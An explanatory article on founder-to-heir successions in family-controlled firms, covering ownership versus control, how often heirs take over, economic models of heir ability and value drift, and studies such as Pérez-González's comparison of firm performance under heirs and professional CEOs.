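# Founder-to-Heir Transitions in Family-Controlled Firms: Performance, Values and the Case of Inherited Control over AI

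## What passes from founder to heir

A founder-to-heir transition is the handover of a family firm from its founder to a child or other relative. A family firm is one in which a single family holds enough of the shares or votes to decide who runs it. Families control more than half of the publicly traded companies worth at least $500 million in 27 countries, according to a count cited in Pérez-González's *Inherited Control and Firm Performance*. An heir is a relative of the founder or of the departing chief executive (CEO), by blood, marriage or adoption, who takes over control or management. A family succession is a change of CEO in which the new CEO is an heir. A professional CEO has no family tie to the controlling family and may come from inside or outside the firm. A founder combines the power to decide, the skill to run the business and a set of convictions about what the business is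 for, but a successor may get only some of these.

In 2021 Inditex, the Spanish group that owns the clothing chain Zara, announced that Marta Ortega, the founder's daughter, would become non-executive chair and that Óscar García Maceiras, from outside the family, would become CEO. The shares fell by more than 5 percent, according to a July 2026 post on the blog of ECGI, the European Corporate Governance Institute. Economía Digital's *La 'trinidad' de Inditex, Marta Ortega, García Maceiras e Ignacio Fernández* (2026) reports that five years later the two still led the company and sales had reached a record. The family kept control but left daily management to someone else. Neither the share price nor the sales figures can show whether Ortega shares the founder's ideas about how to run a retailer.

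### Ownership, votes and management

Early research on whether family firms do better or worse than others produced contradictory results. In *How do family ownership, control and management affect firm value?*, Villalonga and Amit (2005) attributed part of the contradiction to earlier studies' failure to distinguish ownership, control and management. Ownership is the family's share of the equity, and so of the profits. Control is its share of the votes, which determines who sits on the board and who becomes CEO. Management is running the firm, especially as CEO.

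A family can hold a larger share of a firm's votes than of its equity in several ways. Super-voting shares carry many votes each, so a founder or heir can own a minority of the company and still outvote everyone else. In a pyramid, the family owns a majority of a holding company that owns a majority of the firm. With 51 percent at each level, the family controls the firm while owning about 26 percent of it. Voting pacts among shareholders have a similar effect, as do cross-holdings, in which the firm owns shares in a company above it in the chain of control.

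Companies combine the three elements very differently, as Bennedsen, Lu and Mehrotra (2025) show in *What is a Family Firm and Why Does It Matter?* At Hermès, the French luxury house, more than 70 relatives own about 70 percent of the shares, a family trust protects their control, and the CEO, Axel Dumas, is a sixth-generation descendant of the founder. The two families behind the drug company Roche own a large stake and have seats on the board, but no relative works in senior management. At the Japanese carmaker Suzuki, the founding family has owned less than one percent of the shares on average for more than 70 years, yet every CEO between the founder and the present one was an adopted son who had married into the founder's line.

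A family can pass on management, and the influence that comes with it, with hardly any shares. It can also pass on votes without management, as at Inditex. With super-voting shares, it can even sell most of its stake and keep the votes. Or it can pass on shares alone, to heirs who remain large but passive investors. Usage of the word "control" varies. Scur, in *All in the family*, uses "succession in control" for any change of CEO, whoever owns the shares. More commonly, control means the power to choose and dismiss the CEO, which an heir can have without ever holding the job.

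### Control, competence and values

Control is the easiest part of an inheritance to trace, because a will, gift or trust can transfer votes on a fixed date, and the transfer can usually be confirmed in the share register.

Competence, the ability to run the business well, cannot be transferred by deed. An heir can learn some of it at the founder's side, and a few related assets may pass more easily to a relative than to a stranger. Xu and colleagues (2015) studied Chinese family firms and found that a founder's political connections affected whether a second-generation family member became CEO, chair or a director. *Determinants of CEO Succession Decisions in Family Firms* (Goergen and Mira, 2026), a review of how these firms choose a successor, reports their explanation that outsiders cannot easily take over such connections.

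The founder's values are the priorities and principles behind the firm's choices, such as how much risk to take for growth or what the firm owes its workers. Value transmission means passing these values to later controllers, and value drift means that later controllers gradually depart from them. Drift can be for better or worse, since founders are sometimes wrong. A capable heir may not share the founder's values, and sharing them doesn't prevent an heir from ruining the firm. Inherited control of a powerful AI system raises the same questions of who holds control, whether they can use it well and what they will use it for.

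An upbringing that passes on the founder's values may also leave the heir somewhat less competent to run the firm. *Underperformance in Family Successions* (Kustec, Ostergaard and Sasson, 2025) found that most heirs who become CEO in Norway have a place in the firm years beforehand. It suggests that families do this partly to keep the younger generation loyal to the firm's culture, and that heirs who grow up watching their parents run the business may absorb fixed ideas about how to run it and be slow to change course when they should.

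### The founder's three options

A founder who retires can sell the firm, appoint a relative as CEO, or appoint a professional CEO while the family keeps control. Morck (2025) sets out the trade-offs between selling and keeping control. Selling frees the family from the burden of governing the firm and greatly reduces its risk by letting it spread its money over many investments. But the family loses the power, status and perks that came with the firm, and its wealth then depends on how well other people govern other companies. A family that stays keeps the power and perks, but its wealth remains concentrated in one firm.

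Socioemotional wealth is management scholars' term for the non-financial value that a family draws from its firm, including identity, standing in the community and control for its own sake. Goergen and Mira describe it as the source of a strong desire to hand the firm to the next generation. A family that accepts lower profits to keep a relative in charge may therefore be getting what it wants, while outside shareholders earn less and get none of the standing. Socioemotional wealth is distinct from the founder's values, because a family can care intensely about keeping the firm and have little interest in the principles on which the founder ran it.

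Founders without a willing or able heir must decide how much to trust an outsider. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2016), described by Goergen and Mira, 173 executives read succession scenarios and rated how well a professional CEO would look after the firm and its relationships over the long term. They expected better stewardship when the scenario included a larger bonus, and worse when competition in the industry was fierce. These results are evidence of what people in a founder's position believe about hired CEOs, but not of how hired CEOs behave.

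The first handover also differs from later ones. Wasserman (2003), reviewed by Goergen and Mira, gave four reasons. Founders are more attached to the business than later generations are, and they usually stay involved after stepping down. They own more of the equity than relatives who succeed them, which gives them substantial control. And most of them hand over to professional CEOs. Goergen and Mira add that the points about equity and professional successors hold less well outside the United States. Wasserman's data also came from 202 internet start-ups, which are unusual businesses. Their founders were more likely to give way to a professional once they had finished developing a product, or when they needed new money and investors had the leverage to demand a change. Founders of long-established family firms may never face such investors.

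Still, other evidence suggests that the first handover is special. Villalonga and Amit studied Fortune 500 firms from 1994 to 2000 and found that the lower market value of firms with descendants as CEO came entirely from the second generation. (Third-generation firms have by definition survived longer, which biases the comparison in their favor.) Most research nevertheless pools first and later successions, so findings about "family successions" are only partly about founders.

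Families also get little practice at succession, which happens only every 20 to 25 years on average. ECGI's *Who gets the job* cites a Deloitte survey in which 85 percent of family firms called succession planning critical but 57 percent had a plan.

### How often an heir takes over

Estimates run from two thirds of successions to almost none, and most of the spread comes from which firms the researchers counted.

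Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues studied 5,334 Danish successions from 1994 to 2002 and found that a relative took over in about a third. Their sample was drawn from private and public limited liability companies, so it includes firms with no controlling family. In almost half of the family successions, the job went to a spouse, sibling or parent, so only a little over one in six of all the successions passed from parent to child.

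The figure for the United States is similar, but for different reasons. Pérez-González identified 335 successions in listed companies between 1980 and 2001, of which 122, or 36.4 percent, went to a relative of the departing CEO, the founder or a large shareholder. Each company dated from before 1971 and had a shareholder with at least 5 percent, two or more relatives among its directors, officers or shareholders, or a founder still active as an executive or director. He chose these companies because family succession was likely in them, so the share among listed US companies in general must have been lower. Within his sample, the share of successions that went to relatives fell from 48 percent in the 1980s to 31 percent in later years.

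In Norway the share going to relatives is 67 percent. Kustec and colleagues included only firms, most of them private, in which the departing CEO's family owned at least 33.4 percent, enough under Norwegian law to block major decisions, and stayed above that threshold afterwards. That rule is sensible for comparing one kind of CEO with another, but it excludes every founder who chose to sell. In about 30 percent of CEO changes in Norwegian family firms, the family's stake fell below the threshold, usually to zero or close to it. If these cases are counted as a third outcome, the share going to relatives drops to roughly 47 percent. Norwegian successors are also more likely than Danish ones to come from the next generation, and 68 percent are children of the outgoing CEO, according to BI Norwegian Business School's *Intergenerational ownership and CEO transition*.

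At the other extreme is *Nepotism or Stewardship?*, a 2026 study of listed family firms around the world by Barroso, Kowalewski and Luitel. In the breakdown they gave ECGI, 55 percent of more than 1,600 CEO appointments replaced one hired CEO with another, 36 percent replaced a family CEO with a hired one, and 9 percent replaced a hired CEO with a family member. Direct handovers from one relative to another were almost nonexistent. Hermès fits the 9 percent group, since Axel Dumas succeeded Patrick Thomas, a CEO from outside the family. The figures imply that a relative replaced about one in seven departing hired CEOs, which is hard to reconcile with the 42 percent that Amore and colleagues (2021), cited by Goergen and Mira, found in Italian firms. One dataset is too little evidence to conclude that handovers between relatives have ended, even among listed companies.

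The definition of a family firm matters as much as the choice of country. In a survey of 122 papers, Bennedsen and colleagues counted 29 different definitions. They cite a Danish exercise in which over 95 percent of companies qualify when a family firm is defined as any company in which one person or family owns more than half the shares. The figure falls to 77 percent if a family member must also be in top management, 50 percent if at least two relatives must be in the firm, and well below 25 percent if two generations are required. Loose definitions also include companies like Microsoft under Bill Gates, who never planned to hand it to his children. Such founder-run companies tend to do well, so counting them makes family firms as a group look better than those run by heirs.

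### Measuring performance

Succession studies mostly rely on two measures. One is operating return on assets, which is a firm's earnings before interest and taxes divided by the book value of its assets (their value in the accounts). A firm with $200 million of assets that earns $20 million before interest and taxes has an operating return on assets of 10 percent. If earnings fall to $16 million under the founder's son, the return falls to 8 percent, which one author may report as a drop of two percentage points and another as a drop of 20 percent. A two-point drop is also proportionally larger when the starting return is lower. The average return was about 14 percent in Pérez-González's US companies and 6.5 percent in the Danish ones, so losing two points would remove a seventh of the return in the US companies and nearly a third in the Danish ones.

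The market-to-book ratio compares what investors think a firm is worth with what its accounts show. Suppose the same firm owes $120 million, which leaves shareholders $80 million of its $200 million in assets on paper, and its shares trade for $180 million. The ratio is the debt plus the market value of the shares, divided by the book value of the assets. That gives 300/200, or 1.5, close to the US average in Pérez-González's sample. (The full formula also adjusts for deferred taxes.) If the son's appointment worries investors and the shares lose $30 million in value, the ratio falls to 1.35 before he has made any decisions.

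Operating return on assets measures what the firm earned, while the market-to-book ratio reflects investors' expectations, which can be wrong. The ratio is also available only for listed companies, so it can't be used for most of the Danish and Norwegian firms. Both measures can also be misleading about values. An heir who keeps the founder's promise never to lay off staff in a slump may show a worse return than one who breaks it.

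### Why values are harder to measure

To detect whether an heir's priorities have drifted from the founder's, a researcher must measure the founder's before the handover and the heir's after it. No register records a founder's priorities, and hardly anyone measures them in time. Even the intention to keep the firm in the family is hard to observe. Bennedsen and colleagues point out that a founder who very much wants a child to take over may get a tempting offer and sell, and in the data this looks the same as an entrepreneur who meant to sell from the start. They also find it hard to measure how deeply a family's preferences shape its firm. Few studies try to do this systematically, and those that do often just count the relatives who work there.

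Researchers therefore use three stand-ins for values. The first is what founders and heirs say their values are in surveys and interviews. This is the most direct measure, but heirs have good reason to profess loyalty to a parent's principles whether or not they share them. The second is conduct, such as whether the firm keeps its promises to workers after the founder has gone. Conduct is harder to fake, but it also reflects ability and luck. An heir who closes a factory may care less about the town than the founder did, or may have run out of money. The third is legal documents, including trusts, company charters and family constitutions. These record the founder's wishes at a known date, and court records sometimes show what happened when heirs wanted something else. But an heir may follow a trust deed only because the law requires it.

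## Why heirs might fall short or do well: economic models of succession and drift

Economic models give reasons to expect an heir to manage worse than the founder did, and worse than the best available outsider would. They also explain why a founder might sensibly appoint the heir anyway, and they can be used to work out how fast a founder's values fade over the generations. These models show which assumptions a conclusion about heirs depends on, but they are not evidence about actual firms.

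### A small pool of candidates

A founder who insists on a relative has a handful of candidates instead of the hundreds there might otherwise be. Warren Buffett, quoted by Pérez-González, compared this to picking the 2020 Olympic team from the eldest sons of the 2000 gold medalists. Those sons are probably faster than most people but unlikely to be the fastest in the country.

Heirs are likely to be less able than founders because of regression to the mean, the tendency of exceptional people's children to be less exceptional than their parents. Francis Galton described this tendency for physical traits in 1886, and economists have since found it in earnings. Exceptional people usually owe their position to a combination of factors, including genes, upbringing and good luck. Their children benefit from only part of the genes and upbringing, and they don't inherit the luck.

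This example uses invented numbers to show how the two effects combine. Suppose a founder is 2 standard deviations above average in the ability to run a business, which is better than about 98 percent of people. Suppose the correlation between parent and child is 0.4, where 0 would mean no resemblance and 1 a perfect match. The founder's children would then be 0.8 standard deviations above average (0.4 × 2) on average, and would vary around that figure with a standard deviation of about 0.92 (the square root of 1 − 0.4²). If the founder has two children, the better one would average about 1.3 standard deviations above average, and the chance that at least one is as able as the founder would be roughly 18 percent.

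Outsiders drawn at random from the population average 0, but the best of 10 averages about 1.5 and the best of 100 about 2.5. On these figures, the better of two children is about as able, on average, as the best of six or seven strangers. The best of five children averages almost 1.9. The children's average advantage over outsiders shrinks with each generation. If ability passes only from parent to child, the founder's grandchildren average 0.32 and the great-grandchildren 0.13.

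The calculation treats every candidate as an independent draw. But siblings share a second parent and a home, so they tend to resemble each other, and a second child adds less to the pool than an independent draw would. The calculation also underestimates outsiders by treating them as a random sample, because most people who apply to run a company are already well above average.

A more important assumption is that the founder can observe ability. Suppose instead that interviews and track records have a correlation of only 0.5 with an outsider's true ability. The most impressive of 100 outsiders then has an average true ability of 1.25, slightly less than the better child, and the most impressive of 10 averages less than 0.8. Founders have known their children for decades and may judge them more accurately than they judge strangers. But parents are not impartial, and working with a child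 may not reveal much about the child's ability. Pinheiro and Yung (2015), cited by Goergen and Mira, argue that people tend to credit a joint success to the experienced founder, which makes it hard even for heirs to learn how good they are.

The outsiders must also be willing to take the job. If only one in ten would work for a controlling family, a pool of 100 shrinks to 10, and the outsider's lead over the better child falls from about 1.2 standard deviations to 0.2. The lead shrinks further if the most able candidates are the most likely to refuse.

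Families often limit their own choice of heir as well. A founder who always appoints the eldest child cannot pick the more able one, so the heir's expected ability drops from 1.3 back to 0.8. Passing over daughters has the same effect in a family with one son and one daughter. Ahrens and colleagues (2015), also reviewed by Goergen and Mira, found that women made up only 23 percent of family successors in a sample of unlisted German firms, although the chosen daughters had more education and experience than the chosen sons.

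### Why a founder might appoint the weaker manager

A founder who knows the heir is the weaker manager can still have a financial reason to appoint them. *Family Firms* (Burkart, Panunzi and Shleifer, 2003) models a professional CEO who manages better than the heir but can also divert the firm's money. Diversion is occasionally outright theft, but more often it is an inflated salary or contracts with another company that the manager owns. The law limits how much a manager can take, and that limit largely determines whom the founder appoints.

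At the start, the founder owns the whole firm, and no better manager has the money to buy it. The founder decides who will run the firm and how many shares to sell to small investors. If the founder offers the job to a professional, the professional can accept or refuse it. If they accept, the founder decides how closely to monitor them. Finally, the firm earns its revenue, and whoever runs it decides how much to divert.

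Burkart and colleagues solve the model backwards from that last decision. If the heir is in charge, the family diverts as much as the law allows, unless it owns every share. The founder neither gains nor loses from this overall, because investors expect the diversion and pay less for their shares by the same amount. The founder's total is therefore the firm's revenue under the heir plus the pleasure the family gets from running the firm, regardless of how much diversion the law allows.

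When a professional runs the firm, the manager is the one who diverts its resources. The founder can reduce this by monitoring, but each extra bit of monitoring costs more than the last. Small shareholders don't monitor, because each would bear the full cost and receive only a small part of the benefit. The founder will monitor only while holding a large stake. But if that stake is too large, the founder would monitor so closely that the professional would see nothing to gain and turn the job down. The founder can sell some shares to commit to monitoring less.

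Some invented numbers make the trade-off concrete. The firm brings in 100 under the professional and 70 under the heir. The professional could earn 10 elsewhere, and the family values running the firm itself at 10. (In the model's notation, the cost of monitoring is k × m²/2, where m is the share of revenue that monitoring saves; here k is 200.) The heir is then worth 80 to the founder under any legal system. The professional's worth depends on the law:

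| Share of revenue a manager can legally divert | Stake the founder keeps | Cost of monitoring | Founder's total with a professional | Founder's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 0 | 90 | Professional |
| 30% | 40% | 4 | 86 | Professional |
| 50% | 80% | 16 | 74 | Heir |

In the first row, the professional can divert 10, which is exactly what another job would pay, so the founder can treat it as wages, sell every share and leave. In the second row, the founder must remain a large shareholder to limit the diversion to 10. In the third row, monitoring costs 16, and hiring the professional also means giving up the 10 that the family gets from running the firm itself. The total of 26 exceeds the 20 that the professional adds, after pay, to what the heir would bring in. The founder switches from the professional to the heir when the law lets a manager take about 42 percent of revenue.

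Legal protection for investors doesn't change the founder's choice at the extremes. If the family valued running the firm at 20 or more, the founder would choose the heir even under perfect protection. If the heir's revenue and the family's pleasure in running the firm together came to 25 or less, the founder would hire the professional even with no protection.

Burkart and colleagues also solved a version in which the founder and the professional can collude and split the diverted money. Monitoring then helps the founder get a bigger share of that money but does nothing for small shareholders. As the law weakens, the founder still switches from hiring a professional to appointing the heir, but does so sooner. This version better explains why buyers usually pay extra for a controlling block of shares, since control brings a share of the diverted money. In the first version, the block sells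 at a discount because its owner pays for all the monitoring.

Cross-country patterns are consistent with the model. Burkart and colleagues cite a study of the largest firms in 27 wealthy economies. In countries with good investor protection, 34 percent of these firms had no controlling shareholder, compared with 16 percent elsewhere. But countries also differ in many other ways that could
 explain the gap. Ansari and colleagues (2014), whose work is reviewed by Goergen and Mira, provide a closer test using French, German and British family firms. They found that a firm was less likely to appoint a relative if it had also listed its shares on a US or UK exchange, which subjects it to stricter rules. But firms choose whether to do this, and a family that plans to keep the top job for a child has reason not to. The model leaves out this choice, since its founders cannot opt into a stricter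 legal regime.

Burkart and colleagues assumed that heirs are worse managers than professionals, pointing to early performance studies, and asked when founders would appoint heirs anyway. Their model is therefore not evidence that heirs manage worse. It does, however, imply a problem with comparing the two kinds of successor. Where the law is weak, founders hire a professional only when the gain in skill is very large. The firms that do so probably have unusually weak heirs or unusually strong outside candidates, so their results are a poor guide to what would happen if other families hired professionals.

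### What the family gets, and who pays for it

Private benefits of control are gains that a controlling family receives from being in charge and other shareholders do not. Burkart and colleagues use the term only for gains made at other shareholders' expense. They call the rest "amenity potential", a concept close to socioemotional wealth. An example is a founder's pleasure at seeing a daughter run the company that bears the family name. That pleasure itself costs outside shareholders nothing, but they may lose money if the daughter is the weaker candidate.

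In the model, investors foresee this and pay less for their shares, so the founder bears the whole cost. But real shareholders may have bought their shares years before anyone knew who would succeed the founder. Pérez-González concluded that minority investors probably do bear much of the cost. He also estimated from US stock market values that the private benefits of naming a family CEO are worth at least 15 percent of the firm, reasoning that a family would not accept such a loss in value without getting something in return. That figure may overstate the family's gain. A family with a fifth of the shares bears only a fifth of the loss, so a benefit worth 3 percent of the firm would justify the appointment. The family may also not have foreseen the loss.

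By the same arithmetic, appointing an heir costs a family least when it has many votes and few shares. Ansari and colleagues found that the more a family's share of the votes exceeded its share of the profits, the more likely it was to appoint one of its own as CEO.

### Wealth and effort

An heir may have the founder's talent but make little effort to use it. Andrew Carnegie wrote in 1891 that a parent who leaves a son enormous wealth "generally deadens the talents and energies of the son". Economists call this the Carnegie conjecture.

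Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen, in *The Carnegie Conjecture* (1993), tested whether large inheritances lead people to work less, using US tax records that link people who died around 1982 to their heirs. Among single people, 18.2 percent of those who inherited about $150,000 stopped working within two to three years, compared with 4.6 percent of those who inherited less than $25,000, according to IZA World of Labor's *Inheritance, bequests, and labor supply*. The difference was much smaller among two-earner couples. About 31 percent of those with large inheritances went down to one earner, compared with 26 percent of those with small ones.

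Heirs who keep working seem to cut back only a little. IZA World of Labor reports one US estimate that a $125,000 inheritance reduces a man's work by 14 hours a year. Some of the effect may come before the inheritance, since people who expect one can work less in advance, and those due to inherit the most were already less likely to be working. Causation can also run the other way, if parents leave more to children who earn little or who gave up work to care for them.

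Newer studies with far more data support the basic finding. *Parental Death, Inheritance, and Labor Supply in the United States* (Tasar and Voorheis, 2025) found that adult children's wages fall by about $600 a year, or 2 percent, after their last parent dies, and by more if the parents were wealthier. *The Output Cost of Inheritance* (2025) tracked earnings before and after about 135,000 inheritances and 5,000 lottery wins. Earnings fell at every age, but most between 55 and 64, largely because people retired early.

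Carnegie was not concerned with early retirement at 60, and we can infer little from it about a 40-year-old who has just taken over the family business. Heirs who would rather not work can live on dividends, so those who become CEO have chosen to work. If wealth harms these heirs, it probably does so earlier, by weakening their drive to study hard or prove themselves elsewhere. The inheritance studies cannot detect that, and some leave out business families altogether. *Heterogeneity of the Carnegie Effect* (Bø, Halvorsen and Thoresen, 2015) excluded self-employed people from its Norwegian data, partly because a parent who hands over a firm often attaches conditions.

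Those strings may keep an heir working, but inherited money can also encourage effort. In the same US tax data, an inheritance of $100,000 raised the chance that an employee would become self-employed by 3.3 percentage points, from a base of about 20 percent, and self-employed people tend to work longer hours. It is therefore hard to tell why a firm does badly under an heir. Pérez-González wrote that his findings could reflect either regression to the mean or the Carnegie conjecture. The difference matters to a founder, who can influence how a child is raised but not how much talent the child is born with.

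### The case for heirs

In the models so far, the heir differs from an outside manager only in having less talent and more money. Defenders of family succession argue that heirs also have advantages that no outsider has, and that these can outweigh a gap in general ability.

One of these is stewardship, the idea that family managers look after the firm in trust for others. Davis and colleagues (1997), whom Pérez-González cites, argued that such managers get personal satisfaction from the firm's success. An heir with a large stake also has a financial reason to be careful, because any money wasted is the family's, whereas a hired CEO is spending other people's money. Kandel and Lazear (1992) added shame and guilt, since an heir who fails must face the people who built the firm.

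Burkart and colleagues assume the opposite, that a family with outside shareholders will take whatever the law allows. The two views are compatible if heirs are loyal to the family and indifferent to everyone else. That loyalty would protect a firm the family owns outright, but would do little to protect small shareholders in a listed one. In the worked example, stewardship would have to raise the firm's revenue under the heir from 70 to 90 for the heir to be as good for the firm as the professional, after subtracting the professional's pay.

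Heirs may also be more patient. If a new product line will lose money for six years and then make a great deal, a hired CEO who expects to leave after five years would see only the losses. An heir can expect to be there for the profits, and to have children who will benefit too. Family CEOs tend to stay much longer, and those in Pérez-González's sample were on average eight years younger than the others when they took over. But job security also protects bad managers, and it can take outsiders years to tell whether an heir is investing for the long term or failing. Hillier and McColgan (2009), reviewed by Goergen and Mira, found that British family CEOs were less likely than others to leave after a period of weak performance.

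An heir may also have grown up learning things that are useful only inside the firm, such as which suppliers can be relied on in a bad year and why the founder dropped a product that looked profitable. Barnes and Hershon (1976), also cited by Pérez-González, argued that family ties make it easier to cooperate and to pass on such knowledge. In the small-pool illustration, the better of two children needs an advantage of only 0.2 standard deviations to match the best of 10 outsiders, but 1.2 to match the best of 100. Inside knowledge is therefore most likely to make an heir the better choice at a small or unusual firm that attracts few good applicants. A long-serving employee promoted to CEO may have most of this knowledge too.

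Trust is harder for an employee to replace. A supplier that builds a machine to make parts for one customer then depends on that customer to treat it fairly, and a worker who spends ten years learning a process that no other firm uses depends on the employer in the same way. Both will invest more readily if they trust the people in charge to keep their word. A family that has kept its word for 30 years, and whose name is on the building, has a lot to lose by breaking it. Burkart and colleagues acknowledge that a family name can carry a reputation with customers and politicians, and that handing control to an outsider would dilute it. They set the idea aside because it implies that family-controlled firms should be worth more than professionally run ones, other things equal, which they took to be false.

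Family ties can also damage a firm. Lansberg (1983), cited by Pérez-González, observed that founders often have to choose between keeping an incompetent relative and breaking with part of the family. A board can dismiss a professional manager without causing a family rift.

These arguments concern qualities that the small-pool calculation leaves out, so they do not refute it. Only data on actual successions can show whether those qualities make up for the gap in ability.

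### How values fade

Talent and diligence don't determine what an heir wants the firm to do. *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) offers the most useful model for that, describing how any preference or belief passes from parents to children. The model was meant for whole populations and traits such as religion or attitudes to risk, but the mechanism applies equally well to a founder's convictions.

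A child adopts the parent's trait with probability d. Otherwise, the child copies someone at random from the wider population, where a share q has the trait. The child therefore ends up with the parent's trait with probability d + (1 − d) × q. The second term is the probability that the child doesn't adopt the trait from the parent but picks it up from someone else.

Suppose the founder believes that the firm should never lay off workers in a slump, that 10 percent of people agree, and that parents pass on their view half the time, whichever view they hold. The founder's child then agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55 percent. The grandchild may learn the principle from a parent who kept it, or may recover it from outside after the parent dropped it. As long as d and q stay fixed, the chance that generation n holds the trait is

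q + (1 − q) × dⁿ

which gives 55 percent for the children, 33 percent for the grandchildren and 21 percent for the great-grandchildren. The chance that the principle survives without a break is lower, at 55, 30 and 17 percent.

The formula has the same form as regression to the mean. The founder begins far from the rest of society, and each generation closes a fixed proportion of the remaining gap, until the family is no more likely to hold the principle than anyone else. A higher d slows this convergence. If parents succeed 80 percent of the time, the figures become 82, 68 and 56 percent. A founder's convictions are also more likely to disappear when few other people share them. If 60 percent of people already agreed with the founder, the chances would be 80, 70 and 65 percent even with d at 0.5.

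Agreement between parent and child is therefore weak evidence that the parent passed anything on. In that last case, 80 percent of children would agree with the founder, but so would 60 percent of strangers. Surveys that measure how closely heirs resemble their parents need the same comparison with strangers.

Parents can also decide how hard to try. Bisin and Verdier assume what they call imperfect empathy, meaning that parents care about their children's lives but judge them by their own preferences, and so want children who share their values. Teaching those values takes time and money. Under a simple assumption about costs, which Bisin and Verdier (2023) set out in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, parents choose

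d = (1 − q) × ΔV

where ΔV measures how much they mind having a child who thinks differently. Parents with a rare trait try harder, because they can't rely on society to do the job for them. If ΔV is 0.8 and q is 0.1, the founder's side chooses a d of 0.72. The majority, whose children will probably agree with them anyway, choose only 0.08. The chances for the founder's line rise to 75, 58 and 47 percent, if the population stays as it is.

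That is much slower drift, but it requires each generation to care as much as the founder did and to make the same effort. It also assumes that teaching at home works regardless of outside influences. Under the heading "It takes a village to raise a child", Bisin and Verdier considered a case in which a parent's teaching takes hold only if the child also meets a role model with the same trait. With the same ΔV of 0.8, the founder's d falls from 0.72 to less than 0.01, and the founder's child has about an 11 percent chance of holding the principle, compared with 10 percent for a stranger. If teaching at home depends on such role models, choosing the child's surroundings may matter more for a founder with unusual principles than any amount of instruction. Bisin and Verdier also model parents who choose neighbors, schools and friends for this purpose. Bringing the child into the firm at an early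 age could serve the same purpose, if the people who work there still share the founder's outlook.

The share of the population holding each trait also changes over time. If parents with one trait are always better at passing it on, that trait eventually takes over. If both groups adjust their effort as in the formula above, the population settles at a mixture of the two traits, split evenly if both groups care equally about passing on their own. For a single family, the direction of change during its own few generations matters most. Suppose support for the no-layoffs principle rises from 10 to 40 percent while the grandchildren are growing up. Their chance of holding it becomes 48 percent instead of 33, though the parents did nothing different. If support fell instead, the grandchildren would be less likely to hold the principle, and it would look as if their upbringing had failed.

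Many values are matters of degree, such as how much debt is too much. In the simplest models of such values, a child's position is a weighted average of the parent's and society's, so every family drifts steadily toward the middle. Spiro (2020), covered in Bisin and Verdier's survey, found that parents who look ahead will act more extreme than they really are to offset society's influence. This slows the drift but does not stop it. A founder who hates debt might teach an heir that the firm must never borrow, and the heir might then refuse to borrow in a year when the founder would have.

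These models leave out the founder's ability to choose a successor. If two children each have a 55 percent chance of sharing the no-layoffs principle and form their views independently, there is about an 80 percent chance that at least one shares it. But a founder who chooses for values has less freedom to choose for ability. If only one child shares the principle, and convictions are unrelated to talent, that child's expected ability is 0.8, well below the 1.3 expected of the more able of the two. Among 100 outsiders, about 10 would share the principle, and the best of those 10 would average 1.5. However, the founder would have to identify those 10, and all 100 would have a reason to claim that they agreed.

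## Before-and-after comparisons and stock market reactions

The simplest test of whether heirs do worse is to compare the companies they run with companies run by other people. Villalonga and Amit compared the market-to-book ratios of 508 of the largest US companies. The average ratio was 3.12 at companies with the founder as CEO, 1.74 where a descendant was CEO, 2.04 where a family firm had a hired CEO, and 1.95 at companies with no founding family. Their regressions, which control for a company's age and sales growth, gave similar results. The ratio was 1.16 higher with a founder CEO than at a nonfamily company and 0.23 lower with a descendant CEO, although the second difference is only marginally significant.

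Founders and descendants move the average in opposite directions, so a study that groups them as "family CEOs" may find no effect. Villalonga and Amit found no effect until they separated founders from descendants.

The founder's presence seems to matter more than the founder's job title. Where the founder had become chair and hired a CEO, the ratio averaged 2.81, almost as high as under a founder CEO. Where a descendant was chair, it averaged about the same with a descendant as CEO (1.74) as with a hired CEO (1.81). Much of the drop from founder to heir may therefore come from losing the founder, which no successor could have prevented.

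It may also have little to do with either of them. A founder who still runs one of the country's largest companies has usually built it within one working life, so the company is young and growing fast, and investors pay extra for growth. By the time an heir takes over, growth has often slowed, and the ratio would have fallen under anyone. Poor prospects can also lead to an heir taking over, if the company attracts neither a buyer nor a good outside candidate and the job goes to a son by default. Villalonga and Amit's results held up after they corrected statistically for this kind of selection, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why families keep control. The pattern is also not universal, since French researchers found that descendants' firms do well.

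### The same company before and after

Pérez-González avoided some of these problems by comparing each company's profits before and after a succession. A strong brand or a bad location affects both figures, so subtracting one from the other removes its effect.

His selection rules cut a list of 4,668 US companies to 335, each with one succession, and heirs took over at 122 of them. Before the handover, operating return on assets averaged 14.1 percent at companies that went on to appoint an heir and 13.9 percent at the others, and the two groups' market-to-book ratios were almost identical. They differed more in research spending, which was 2.9 percent of assets before an heir took over and 4.6 percent before a professional did.

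His main method was difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over the same event. He averaged each company's operating return separately for the three years before the succession and the three years after it, leaving out the handover year. The return fell by 1.88 percentage points under heirs and rose by 0.21 points under professionals. The 2.09-point difference measures the effect of choosing an heir only if returns in both groups would have changed by the same amount under the same kind of CEO.

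Pérez-González reported that operating returns fell 14 percent and market-to-book ratios fell 16 percent within three years of a family succession. Both are relative declines, so a return of 14 percent would fall to about 12 percent.

He also compared each company with others that had performed similarly, relative to their industry, in the year before the succession. This matters because companies that are doing unusually well tend to fall back toward the average whoever is in charge, and both groups had been earning about 3 points more than their industries. The table gives the average changes from both comparisons.

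| New CEO | Successions | Change in operating return | Change in operating return relative to similar companies | Change in market-to-book ratio relative to similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 213 | +0.2 points | +1.5 points | +0.25 |
| Heir | 122 | −1.9 points | −0.6 points | +0.01 |
| Heir from a selective college | 68 | About 0 | +1.0 points | +0.13 |
| Heir from another or unknown college | 54 | −4.3 points | −2.6 points | −0.13 |

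The gap in operating return between heirs and professionals is about 2 points, both in the raw figures and when companies are measured against similar ones. In the raw figures, nearly all of the gap comes from a decline under heirs. Measured against similar companies, about 70 percent of it comes from an improvement under professionals, and the decline under heirs is too small to distinguish from zero. Gains under professionals also account for almost all of the gap in market-to-book ratios. On average, companies stayed roughly level with their peers under heirs and moved ahead under professionals, so it is too strong to say that heirs damage companies.

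Pérez-González's sample selection may have affected his result. A company had to be listed in 1994 to be included, but a third of the successions took place between 1980 and 1990. This creates survivor bias, because an heir who bankrupted the company in 1987 is missing from the sample. If heirs are more likely than professionals to destroy a company, the true gap is larger than the measured one. But a company that was sold at an excellent price in 1987 is also missing, so the direction of the bias is uncertain. Pérez-González also dropped 40 companies where the outgoing or incoming CEO had lasted less than two years. Boards can dismiss a failing professional more easily than the founder's son, so this rule may have removed some of the worst professional hires and made professionals look better than they were.

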